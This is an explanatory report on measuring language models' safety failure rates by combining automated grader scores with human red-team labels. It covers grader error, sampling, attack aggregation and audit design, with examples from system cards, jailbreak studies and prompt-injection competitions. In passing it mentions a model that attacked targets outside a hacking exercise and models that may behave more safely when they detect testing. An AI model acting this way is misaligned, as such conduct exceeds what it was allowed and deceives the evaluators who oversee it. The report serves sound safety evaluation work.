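# Combining automated grader scores with human red-team results to estimate a model's safety failure rate

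## Two kinds of evidence about how often a model fails

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each model before release to see how often it breaks their safety rules. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers try to get the model to produce something it should refuse and record how often they succeed. A prompt that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse is called a jailbreak.

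Suppose a safety rule forbids a model to give usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and an attacker puts a request for them in a short story about a chemist. The failure rate, θ, is the share of such attempts in which the reply contains usable instructions. Many papers call this kind of number an attack success rate. It needs careful definition because it depends heavily on the kind of attack. A model might fail on 5% of requests framed as fiction and on almost none of the plain ones.

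There are two common ways to estimate θ. The first is to run human trials, in which a human red-teamer makes one attempt against the model and people then decide whether the output broke the rule. People can read a reply in context, and a chemist can notice that a recipe lacks a crucial step. But human trials are expensive, so teams run few of them. If the true failure rate is 5% and a team runs 50 trials, it has about a one in thirteen chance of seeing no failures, and about a one in ten chance of seeing five or more and reporting a rate of 10% or higher. With only 50 trials, chance alone can produce errors this large, even when the team does its job properly.

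Human red-teamers also choose what to try. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red-teaming as a measurement problem, compares fifty testers who spend an hour each across many kinds of attack with five experts who spend ten hours each on a single kind. The larger group tries more kinds of attack and the experts build harder ones, so the two would probably find different failure rates for the same model, even though both work fifty hours in total. The chapter concludes that free-form red-teaming finds failures nobody expected but is a poor basis for standardised measurement, because nobody knows beforehand how hard the attacks are or how much they cover. That seems right, and it matters for anyone who wants to put human results into a formula.

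The other way is to use a grader, an automated rule that reads a transcript (the record of one exchange) and marks it as a failure or not. The grader, which many papers call a judge, may be a keyword match, a trained classifier, or another language model with the safety rule in its prompt. Scoring one more transcript costs little beyond computing time, so a developer can score tens of thousands. But graders make systematic mistakes, which do not cancel out over many transcripts. A grader might flag the story about the chemist because it is full of laboratory vocabulary, though it contains no usable step. It might pass a reply that opens with a refusal and then gives the recipe. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as one between expensive, reliable labels and cheap, noisy ones, and stresses that the noise is systematic.

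Calling the human labels reliable is partly a convention. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat the human verdict as the truth and assume that human labellers either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes. Some assumption like this is necessary because θ is undefined without it. But real labellers disagree, and a sloppy labelling procedure will make every estimate that uses the labels less accurate.

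### From the failure rate to the flag rate

Two numbers from medical testing describe a grader's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of non-failures that it does not flag. A grader with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95 catches four in five failures and wrongly flags one in twenty non-failures.

A useless grader can score perfectly on either sensitivity or specificity alone. For example, a grader that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, and it gives every model a 100% failure rate. Youden's J accounts for both measures by adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1. It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that flags everything or decides by coin toss.

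What a grader delivers is a flag rate, p, the share of transcripts it marks as failures. To see how p relates to θ, follow a transcript picked at random. With probability θ it is a true failure, and the grader then flags it with probability equal to the sensitivity. With probability 1 − θ it is harmless, and the grader flags it anyway with probability 1 − specificity. These are the only two routes to a flag, so the flag rate is their sum:

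p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Lee and colleagues derive the same equation for the share of answers a grader marks correct, and Stanford AIMS Lab gives it for the attack success rate.

If the model's true failure rate is 5% and the grader has the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 given above, then 500 of 10,000 transcripts are true failures. The grader flags 400 of them and misses 100. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 harmless transcripts. That makes 875 flags, a flag rate of 8.75% compared with the true failure rate of 5%, and 54% of the flags are false.

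Harmless transcripts outnumber failures by nineteen to one, so this grader's small error rate on harmless transcripts produces more flags than its good detection rate on failures. The rarer failures are, the larger the share of flags that are false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives an example from an automated monitor that scores the behaviour of OpenAI's models for severity from 0 to 4. Outside synthetic tests built to check the monitor, every level 4 score so far has been a false positive.

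Rearranging the equation makes the distortion easier to see:

p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ

For the example grader, p is 5% plus three quarters of θ, so a model that never fails still gets a flag rate of 5%. The flag rate also understates progress. If the developer halves the true failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, the flag rate falls by only roughly a fifth, from 8.75% to about 6.9%.

The flag rate can also be too low. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect grader overstates low failure rates and understates high ones, with a crossover that depends on its two error rates. For the example grader, the crossover is at 20%, and a model that fails half the time would get a flag rate of 42.5%. Whether a grader overstates the rate when failures are rare depends on its specificity. If the specificity rises to 0.999 and the sensitivity stays at 0.80, the crossover falls to about 0.5%. The model that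 fails 5% of the time then gets a flag rate of 4.1%, which makes it look safer than it is.

### Why more transcripts do not help

An estimate can be wrong because of variance or bias. Variance measures how much the estimate would scatter if someone repeated the whole test with fresh transcripts, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. Bias is the gap between the average of all those repeated estimates and the true failure rate. In the example, the bias for this model is 3.75 percentage points. Mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, and its square root gives the typical size of the error.

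Scoring more transcripts shrinks the variance. It does nothing to the bias, because the number of transcripts appears nowhere in the flag-rate equation. Here is the example grader again, on a model with a true failure rate of 5%, assuming that the transcripts are independent of one another:

| Transcripts scored | Standard error (points) | Typical 95% interval | Typical miss from 5% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
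| 100 | 2.8 | 3.2% to 14.3% | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 7.0% to 10.5% | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 8.2% to 9.3% | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 8.6% to 8.9% | 3.8 |

With 100 transcripts, the interval is wide but contains the true failure rate. With 1,000, it no longer does. With 100,000, the developer has a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and the last 99,000 transcripts have added almost no information about the true failure rate.

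With correct labels, 100 human trials of the same kind of attack have a standard error of 2.2 points and no bias, so their typical miss is also 2.2 points, well below that of the 100,000 graded transcripts. If the grader's bias had been half a point, the graded transcripts would have had a much smaller typical miss than the human trials. A biased estimate with low variance can be more accurate than an unbiased one with high variance, which is why Shen and colleagues judge their methods by mean squared error and accept some bias in return for less variance. Which kind of evidence is more accurate here depends on the size of the grader's bias, and measuring that requires comparing the grader's scores with human labels.

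### What developers report in 2026

The large developers already collect both kinds of evidence. Their recent system cards report rates from automated graders in tables and human red-team results mostly in prose.

For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports results on harmful requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation), the model's harmless response rate was 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points, so about 5.3% of replies counted as failures. Anthropic describes its grading here as "deliberately conservative" and explains that many of the flagged replies about illegal substances actively discouraged drug use. In one, the model declined to name an injection dose and then described how to inject more safely.

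That is a failure if the rule forbids any procedural detail. If the rule forbids only real help towards harm, the flag is a false positive and 5.3% is too high. The margin of 0.73 points doesn't show how much too high, because such a margin normally reflects sampling error and not the grader's bias.

Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts in each domain and described what they found in words, such as that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. This is useful, but it is mainly a check on the model. A check on the grader would count how often it disagreed with the experts. The closest thing to such a check is for ExploitGym, a capability test that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. An automated judge confirms that each attack used the intended flaw, and Anthropic notes that it validated the judge "against expert-audited trajectories",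 without giving error rates. In every case, the judge was the same model that was taking the test.

The human red-teaming in the same card shows how hard it can be to derive a failure rate from such work. Trajectory Labs, an outside contractor, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get cyberattack help past Fable 5.1's safeguards, and reported 11 candidate breaks. A review of the transcripts showed that one candidate involved finding and patching a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into pieces that the policy also permits. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and the remaining four produced one only with the help of a second, weaker model. The number of failures is ten, four or zero, depending on what counts as a failure. The denominator is also unclear, because requests within a long session are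 not separate trials. Anthropic reports the counts and explains them without converting them into a percentage, which was probably the right choice.

OpenAI follows much the same pattern. Its tables give rates of safe completion and of resistance to jailbreaks, but it warns that graders, policies and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores across cards. It also cautions that it built the main test sets from difficult cases, so their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Subject-matter experts validated the examples that OpenAI uses to test its misuse monitors. This is a sensible use of expert time, since a monitor's measured accuracy can be no more reliable than the labels used to test it. OpenAI reports the human red-teaming separately. Four private firms combined human expertise with automated methods to look for jailbreaks, and found none that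 met OpenAI's severity criteria.

Some of the outside results in the card are raw counts, which let readers calculate the sampling error. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put the model through simulated hacking exercises and found that it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, a rate with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Readers can't tell from these counts how often the person or automated grader scoring the runs made mistakes.

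Scoring error matters most when the counts are tiny. In a simulation of the model's use inside the company, OpenAI's automated monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour over 54,218 tasks, against 73 for the previous model. The new model's flag rate is 0.063%, but a monitor with a specificity of 99.94% would raise about 34 flags even on a model that never misbehaved. The drop from 73 to 34 may well be real, but we can't tell from the flags alone how much serious misbehaviour remains.

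Reported rates of zero have the opposite problem. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives a violation rate of 0.00 on harmful chat requests and 0.01 or 0.02 when users add a jailbreak, depending on the configuration. It separately mentions that outside evaluators red-teamed the refusal boundary. If an automated grader produced the 0.00, the flag-rate equation implies that false alarms were very rare on those transcripts. But the equation doesn't show how sensitive the grader was, because a grader that missed every failure would also have returned 0.00. Only human labels on the same transcripts could rule that out.

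## Making both sources measure the same rate

Human labels can supplement a grader's score only if both measure the same failure rate. Suppose a model fails in 9.5% of trials in a human campaign, while the estimate from a grader, corrected for its known errors, is 3%. If both numbers are noisy estimates of the same rate θ, a weighted average will usually be more accurate than either. But if the human testers mostly held long conversations and the automated run mostly sent single plain requests, both numbers may be right for their own kind of test, and an average of about 6% would not estimate the failure rate for either kind.

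Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this mistake to a drug trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a flaw that enrolling more patients would not fix. They argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each reported rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity. Averaging the rates is stricter because it requires the two quantities to be equal.

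### A threat model as a checklist

To pin the quantity down, Chouldechova and colleagues use a threat model with three parts. The success criterion, s, takes a reply and the request behind it and returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. It stands for the verdict an expert would reach by applying the written policy correctly, which graders and labellers only approximate. The goal distribution, D, specifies which harmful requests the attackers pursue and in what proportions. The conditions, C, cover the attackers' resources, information and constraints. For a single attempt, the failure rate is then

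θ = probability that s(reply, goal) = 1, for a goal drawn from D and attacked under C

The rate also depends on an aggregation rule, which turns several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure. This rule matters because most jailbreak papers compute "attack success rate" as the share of goals that the attackers reached, although the name suggests a share of attacks.

Here is the checklist with typical entries for the two kinds of evidence:

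| Part | Automated run | Human campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The rule in the grader's prompt | A labelling guide, or the labellers' own judgement |
| Goals | A fixed list, equally weighted | Whatever the testers choose to try |
| Conditions | One prompt, no feedback | Many turns, with every reply visible |
| Aggregation | One reply, or the best of K | One message, or a whole session |

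It should be filled in before either test starts. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that most mismatches cannot be repaired afterwards without very detailed logs, and they had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing records were not good enough.

### One attempt or the best of many

The rule for aggregating repeated attempts can change a measured rate more than the choice of jailbreak does. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The newer method scored 89% and the older one 31%, but the newer method sampled 392 replies to each request and kept the most harmful-looking one, while the older method sampled only one. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The extra attempts could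 therefore account for the whole gap.

They then tested repetition alone, without a jailbreak, by sending 160 supposedly harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat and sampling 50 replies to each at a setting that makes the output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a failure. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one reply each, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies used different judges, so their numbers are not strictly comparable, but repetition seems to beat most of those jailbreaks, which scored below 60%.

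The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ correctly converts a one-attempt rate, p, into a K-attempt rate only if every goal is equally easy. Suppose one goal in ten has a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other nine are impossible. The average is 1% per attempt, so the formula gives a 98% success rate after 392 attempts, but the attackers would have reached only 10% of the goals.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better conversion. They make n attempts at every goal, fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) to the goals' chances of success, and extrapolate to a larger number of attempts, N:

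rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

Here α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many goals are nearly impossible to reach. If attackers reach half the goals within 20 attempts and α is 0.4, they should reach about 80% within 200. The equal-chances formula would give 99.9%. Using 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

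Human results depend just as heavily on the unit. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people hid instructions in emails, files and web pages that an AI agent would read. The participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analyse 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at hacking-style challenges. Each pair of rates below comes from a single set of records:

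| Evidence | Unit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, all models | Attempt | 3.2% |
| | Attempt submitted for judging | 12.8% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Attempt | 0.5% |
| | Scenario with at least one success | 35.1% |
| Mulla and colleagues | Query | 2.0% |
| | User and challenge | 48.8% |

Someone combining the Claude Opus 4.5 result with a grader's score could start from 0.5% or 35.1%. The right figure depends only on how the automated run counted its attempts.

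### Attackers who adapt

A human tester can try another approach after a refusal, whereas a test with a fixed list of prompts moves on to the next one, so the two methods can produce very different rates. *FERRET* (2026) describes an automated attack system. People who labelled 1,000 examples from it counted 27.4% as successes overall, but only 6% of the single-turn examples.

Automated attackers, like human testers, can now adapt their attacks to the target. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained to test its attacks on the target and revise them. Against GPT-5.1, on scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, this attacker succeeded substantially more often than the human participants had. The OpenAI team then replayed the competition's human attacks on the newer GPT-5.6. None worked, though the grader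 wrongly counted one as a success. When GPT-Red generated new attacks on GPT-5.6 in similar scenarios, it succeeded just under 4% of the time.

Neither number is a general failure rate for GPT-5.6. The human attackers wrote their attacks for older models and could not revise them, so the zero mostly shows that old attacks no longer work. The 4% may also underestimate how often new attackers could succeed, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

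A human success rate can also describe either one person or a group. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared human competitors with an automated search on 29 scenarios that both attempted. The competitors collectively succeeded on 100% of the scenarios, the best individual on 75% and the automated search on 69%. The group therefore beat the automated search by 31 percentage points, and the best individual beat it by 6.

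Mulla and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Users who automated their attacks succeeded on 69.5% of challenges, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But they classified sessions partly by volume, counting those with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. The automated group therefore made more attempts almost by definition, so the result doesn't show that a single automated attempt is more likely to succeed than a manual one.

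An evaluator can check whether adaptation matters by computing 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ for each goal, where p is the first-turn success rate and T is the number of independent attempts, and comparing the average with the attacker's success rate over T adaptive turns. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports this check for an automated attacker with up to ten turns on 100 prompts. Independent attempts would have done better at every number of turns, so the attacker gained nothing from the feedback. But Wallace and colleagues found that a different attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from each query than when it used the same number of queries on independent attempts. An evaluator would therefore have to run the check for each attacker, including human testers.

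### What counts as a failure

Even with identical attacks, two scoring rules can produce different rates. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study that scored one attack on two Claude models with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. This reversal does not necessarily mean that the judges were meant to apply different rules, because a judge's errors can differ between target models. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a red-teaming tournament in which a static analysis tool, which inspects code without running it, accounted for most of the accepted attacks. The human judges awarded no points against one of the five defending models.

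People disagree about labels too, often because the rule is vague. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, clearly not violate it for two, and be borderline for seven. Many of the requests began with "Can you", so a model could say it was able to help without producing anything. The policy also forbade the model to "facilitate" political campaigning, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether generic advice does that. A model that complied with all ten requests would have a failure rate of 10% on a strict reading and 80% on a loose one.

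High agreement between labellers can hide the problem when failures are rare. Suppose two people label 200 transcripts. Both mark 8 as failures, only one marks another 6, and neither marks the remaining 186. They agree on 97% of the transcripts, but the failure rate is 4% if a failure needs both votes and 7% if it needs one. They agree on only 8 of the 14 transcripts that at least one person marked as a failure.

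Evaluators should write the rule for settling such cases before labelling starts. It is reasonable to have two people label each transcript independently and a third decide when they disagree. The final report should then give the number of disagreements and the failure rate under both readings. The grader's prompt should include the same rule. If the prompt counts generic advice as a failure but the labelling guide does not, the evaluator will mistake the difference in definitions for grader error.

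### Repairs

The simplest fix is to score both sources in the same unit. If θ is the chance of failure on one attempt, the automated run should draw one reply per prompt, or average over several, and the human campaign should count every attempt, including abandoned ones. If θ is the chance that a session of up to ten attempts succeeds, the automated attacker also needs ten attempts per goal, with the same feedback that the testers get. The second definition is probably closer to the real danger for models that people attack persistently.

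A difference in the mix of attacks is also fixable if both sources cover the same categories. The evaluator chooses a target mix, computes the human failure rate in each category, and weights those rates by the target shares. Suppose the campaign from the start of this section looked like this, and the target is the mix in the automated run:

| Attack category | Human trials | Failures | Rate | Share of target mix |
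|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 20 | 0 | 0% | 60% |
| Requests framed as fiction | 80 | 4 | 5% | 30% |
| Long conversations | 100 | 15 | 15% | 10% |

The raw human rate is 19 failures in 200 trials, or 9.5%. The reweighted rate is 0.6 × 0% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 3%, the same as the corrected grader score. The raw human rate was higher because the two sources had sampled different attacks.

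Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Plain requests carry 60% of the weight here but were tested in only 20 trials. None of those trials failed, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%, which alone could add about 8 percentage points to the total. Reweighting also can't make up for missing data when one source never tested a category, and such gaps are likely. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss unnatural-looking inputs that automated methods find, and that automated pipelines don't produce some of the strategies people have discovered.

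Running the grader on the human transcripts as well helps to show why the two sources give different rates. Suppose people labelled 9.5% of the human transcripts as failures. The example grader, with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95, would flag about 12% of those transcripts and about 7% of the automated ones. The difference between 9.5% and 12% must come from scoring, because the transcripts are the same. The difference between 12% and 7% comes mainly from the attacks, provided that the grader makes similar mistakes on both sets. This check takes very little extra work, and the doubly scored transcripts can later be used to audit the grader.

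Sometimes the two sources can't be made to measure the same rate, as when the automated run sends single prompts and the testers spend days on one elaborate attack. It is then better to report two rates and say what each one measures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection, presents results from an automated attacker separately from those of the human competition. The competition had run several more times by August 2026, and its organisers had planned new scenarios for each round, so human rates from different rounds may not measure the same thing either.

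### Trials by one tester are not independent

Once the two rates match in definition, the human one still needs an honest sample size. The usual standard error assumes that each trial is a fresh draw, but one tester's trials share that person's skill and favourite tricks. Statisticians measure the resemblance with a within-tester correlation, ρ, which is 0 if it makes no difference who ran a trial and 1 if each tester always gets the same result. When every tester runs m trials, the variance of the overall rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

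design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ten testers each run 20 trials and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 200 trials then carry as much information as about 69 independent ones (200 / 2.9). At a failure rate of 5%, the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points.

At that failure rate, even a correlation of 0.1 means that the testers' underlying success rates have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Since no rate can be below zero, a few testers must succeed often and most hardly ever. The competition data fit this pattern. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family of near-identical successes, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models. The paper's 95% interval for attacks on tool-using agents runs from 4.68% to 4.96%, about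 as narrow as 90,000 independent attempts would give, so it seems not to account for clustering.

Uneven effort increases the design effect further, because the formula then replaces m with a weighted average, the sum of the squared trial counts divided by the total number of trials. In the data of Mulla and colleagues, the median user made 18 attempts and the busiest made 37,698. The busiest user alone brings the weighted average above 6,600. If ρ were only 0.01, the design effect would be at least 67, and the 214,271 attempts would be equivalent to fewer than 3,200 independent ones.

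Adding testers therefore improves the estimate more than adding trials per tester. Forty testers with five trials each also make 200 trials, but at ρ = 0.1 they count as 143 independent trials. Ten testers can never count as more than 10 / 0.1 = 100, however many trials they run. In practice ρ is unknown, so it is safest to compute the standard error from the spread of the testers' individual rates, though with ten testers it will still be rough.

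The same arithmetic applies to the automated run if it draws many replies to each prompt and the prompts represent a wider set of goals. With 100 prompts, 100 replies to each and a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, the 10,000 transcripts give about as much information as 330 independent ones.

### Errors that both sources share

Some errors can remain even when the definitions match and the sample sizes are reported accurately. A model may behave more safely when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose it fails on 5% of attempts in real use but 2% in tests. The human trials and the corrected grader score will then both give a rate of about 2%.

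To see why no weighting can help, write c for the shared error, here −3 points, and b for any bias that only the grader has. The human rate averages θ + c and the grader's score averages θ + c + b. If the grader gets weight w and the human trials get 1 − w, the combined estimate averages

w × (θ + c + b) + (1 − w) × (θ + c) = θ + c + w × b

A smaller w shrinks the grader's own bias, but c stays whole at any weight.

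Shared errors can also make a model look less safe than it is. Wallace and colleagues point out that their tests of GPT-5.6 overstate real attackers' success because they left out the system-level safeguards around the model. Human trials on the same bare model would overstate it too. The labellers and the grader will also both count harmless replies as failures if the labellers don't know enough chemistry to see that a recipe lacks a crucial step and a developer tunes the grader to match their labels.

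To reduce errors like these, an evaluator has to change the test, for example by making trials look like ordinary use, switching on the safeguards that customers will have, or hiring a chemist. Close agreement between the grader and the human testers doesn't make these changes unnecessary, because an error they share shifts both estimates in the same direction.

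## Measuring the grader's errors against human labels

An audit compares the grader's verdicts with human labels on the same transcripts and records the counts in a two-by-two table of correct flags, false flags, missed failures and correct passes. If the evaluator sampled the transcripts properly, the table gives the grader's sensitivity, specificity and bias on the model under test.

### Running the audit

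The evaluator should first freeze the grader's prompt, its underlying model and the cutoff that turns a score into a verdict. Changing the cutoff alone can change the measured rate several times over. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored replies for harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as failures gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

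The example grader, with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95, flagged 875 of 10,000 transcripts. A plain random sample of 400 would contain only about 35 of those, so the evaluator might instead draw 200 at random from the flagged transcripts and 200 from the other 9,125. This is valid if the draw within each group is random and the final estimate weights each group by its true size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the same two conditions for a similar design. Transcripts chosen because they looked interesting don't belong in the sample.

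Transcripts without a verdict should be counted separately. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, used Claude Opus 4.7 as one of its graders. That grader returned no usable verdict on 979 of 21,600 responses, or 4.5%. If the true failure rate is around 5%, many of the failures could be among the ungraded responses.

Labellers should see all the groups shuffled together, without the grader's verdicts, because someone who knows that the grader flagged a transcript will probably look harder for a failure in it. The labelling guide should also tell people to read each transcript to the end. In Gao's *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), two annotators disagreed on five of 80 harmful replies. In two of those cases, a refusal sentence at the start had misled one of them.

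A short practice round before labelling helps. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested the safeguards of frontier models. Its five labellers all scored the same ten examples, discussed the differences and refined the instructions before the main labelling began.

The double labelling, including the third person's decisions on disputes, should be complete before anyone looks at the grader's verdicts. Timm and colleagues instead gave a second label to only 20% of their 600 transcripts, compared the labels with the grader's verdicts, and then relabelled the 84 transcripts on which the two differed. The reviewers changed 18 labels, and the grader's measured miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%. Although the reviewers worked blind, relabelling only the disagreements can only move labels towards the grader. Nobody rechecked the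 other 516 transcripts, where the labeller and the grader could both have been wrong. Rechecking a random share of those would have shown how much such errors affected the miss rate.

Suppose the labellers return these counts for the example grader:

| | Failures in sample | Non-failures in sample | Failures, scaled up | Non-failures, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (200 of 875) | 91 | 109 | 398 | 477 |
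| Not flagged (200 of 9,125) | 2 | 198 | 91 | 9,034 |

The raw counts give a sensitivity of 91/93, or 98%, and a specificity of 198/307, or 64%. Both are far off, because flagged transcripts make up half of the sample but less than 9% of the run. Correcting this means weighting each labelled transcript by the number of transcripts it represents, which is 875/200 (about 4.4) for a flagged one and 9,125/200 (about 45.6) for an unflagged one. The weighted counts give a sensitivity of 398/489, or 81%, a specificity of 9,034/9,511, or 95%, and a true failure rate of 4.9%.

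Skipping this step can make a grader look more accurate than it is. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues drew 400 transcripts, about half of them flagged, and published error rates from the raw counts. In their final labels, 188 of the 194 flagged transcripts and 58 of the 206 unflagged ones were failures, which gives a raw sensitivity of 0.76. If the grader had flagged only a fifth of the replies in the full run, the same failure rates among flagged and unflagged replies would imply a sensitivity of about 0.46.

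### Why labelling only the flags is not enough

Labeling only the flagged transcripts, which are few and full of failures, measures the grader's precision (the share of its flags that are true failures) but gives no information about the failures it missed. *Dear Algo* (2026) points out, in an audit of a grader for search results, that precision doesn't need weights because it concerns a single group.

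Suppose an evaluator labels all 875 flagged transcripts and finds 400 failures, a precision of 46%. If the grader missed no failures, the true failure rate is 4%, and the flag rate of 8.75% is more than double that. If it missed 475, the true rate is 8.75%, the same as the flag rate. If it missed 1,600, the true rate is 20%, and the flag rate is less than half that. The labels can't distinguish these cases. Medical statisticians call this problem partial verification. It arises when only patients who test positive get the definitive test.

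Even a low failure rate among unflagged transcripts can mean more failures than the grader caught. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, scored four million replies from a small Qwen model with two graders, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, and labelled 500 of them blind. Granite caught 85% of the failures that at least one grader had flagged. But 3 of the 96 usable labels from the group that neither grader had flagged were also failures. Scaled to the 3.8 million replies in that group, this implies about 119,000 failures, compared with about 29,000 that at least one grader flagged. Granite's sensitivity across all replies is then about 17%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 35% from sampling error in the unflagged group alone.

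Granite's flag rate was nevertheless 4.4%, close to the weighted human rate of 3.7%, because its about 149,000 false flags roughly offset its about 124,000 misses. A grader can get the overall rate roughly right while missing most of the individual failures.

### How many failures the audit needs

The number of true failures in the audit set limits how well it can measure sensitivity. A random sample of 400 transcripts at a failure rate of 5% contains about 20 failures. If the grader catches 16 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 0.80, with a standard error of

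√(0.80 × 0.20 / 20) = 0.089

and a 95% interval of about ±0.18. The grader might catch nearly all failures or fewer than two-thirds of them. Specificity is much easier to measure, because the same sample contains 380 non-failures. An estimate of 0.95 then has an interval of only about ±0.02.

Narrowing the interval for sensitivity to ±0.05 requires about 246 true failures, or about 4,900 randomly drawn transcripts at this failure rate. Timm and colleagues had 246 true failures, and their interval for the miss rate runs from 18.7% to 29.3%.

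Sampling more flagged transcripts yields more labelled failures, but misses remain scarce. In the example audit, the estimate of missed failures is based on 2 failures found among 200 unflagged transcripts. The exact 95% interval for that share is 0.1% to 3.6%, which corresponds to about 11 to 325 missed failures in the run. Sensitivity could therefore be from 0.55 to 0.97, even though the audit contains 93 labelled failures.

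A labelled sample from the safest models may contain no failures, which leaves no way to measure how often the grader misses them. Timm and colleagues labelled 100 random transcripts each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They found no failures from Opus 4.7. They first found five from GPT-5.5, all missed by the grader, but a second round of labelling reversed all five, so the grader's miss rate on GPT-5.5 went from 100% to undefined. With no failures in the sample, an evaluator can still report the grader's specificity and an upper limit on the model's failure rate, which is 3.6% for 100 transcripts. The evaluator could estimate sensitivity from another model's failures, but only by assuming that the grader makes the same errors on both models.

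### Why agreement scores do not reveal bias

Many papers validate a grader by reporting how often it agrees with people, sometimes with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement the grader and the labellers would reach if each flagged failures at their usual rate but chose which responses to flag at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is a better measure than raw agreement. If people label 5% of responses as failures, a grader that never flags anything agrees with them 95% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

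Neither score shows whether the grader flags too much or too little. Swapping the grader's verdicts with the human labels would turn every false flag into a miss, and both scores would stay the same. Here are three graders on 1,000 transcripts, of which people label 50 as failures:

| Grader | Failures caught | False flags | Agreement | Kappa | Flag rate (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
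| A | 10 | 0 | 96% | 0.32 | 1% |
| B | 30 | 20 | 96% | 0.58 | 5% |
| C | 50 | 40 | 96% | 0.69 | 9% |

All three graders match the human labels on 96% of transcripts, but A's estimate of the failure rate is a fifth of the true rate and C's is nearly twice the true rate. C also has the highest kappa, so someone choosing between B and C on kappa would pick the grader with the larger bias.

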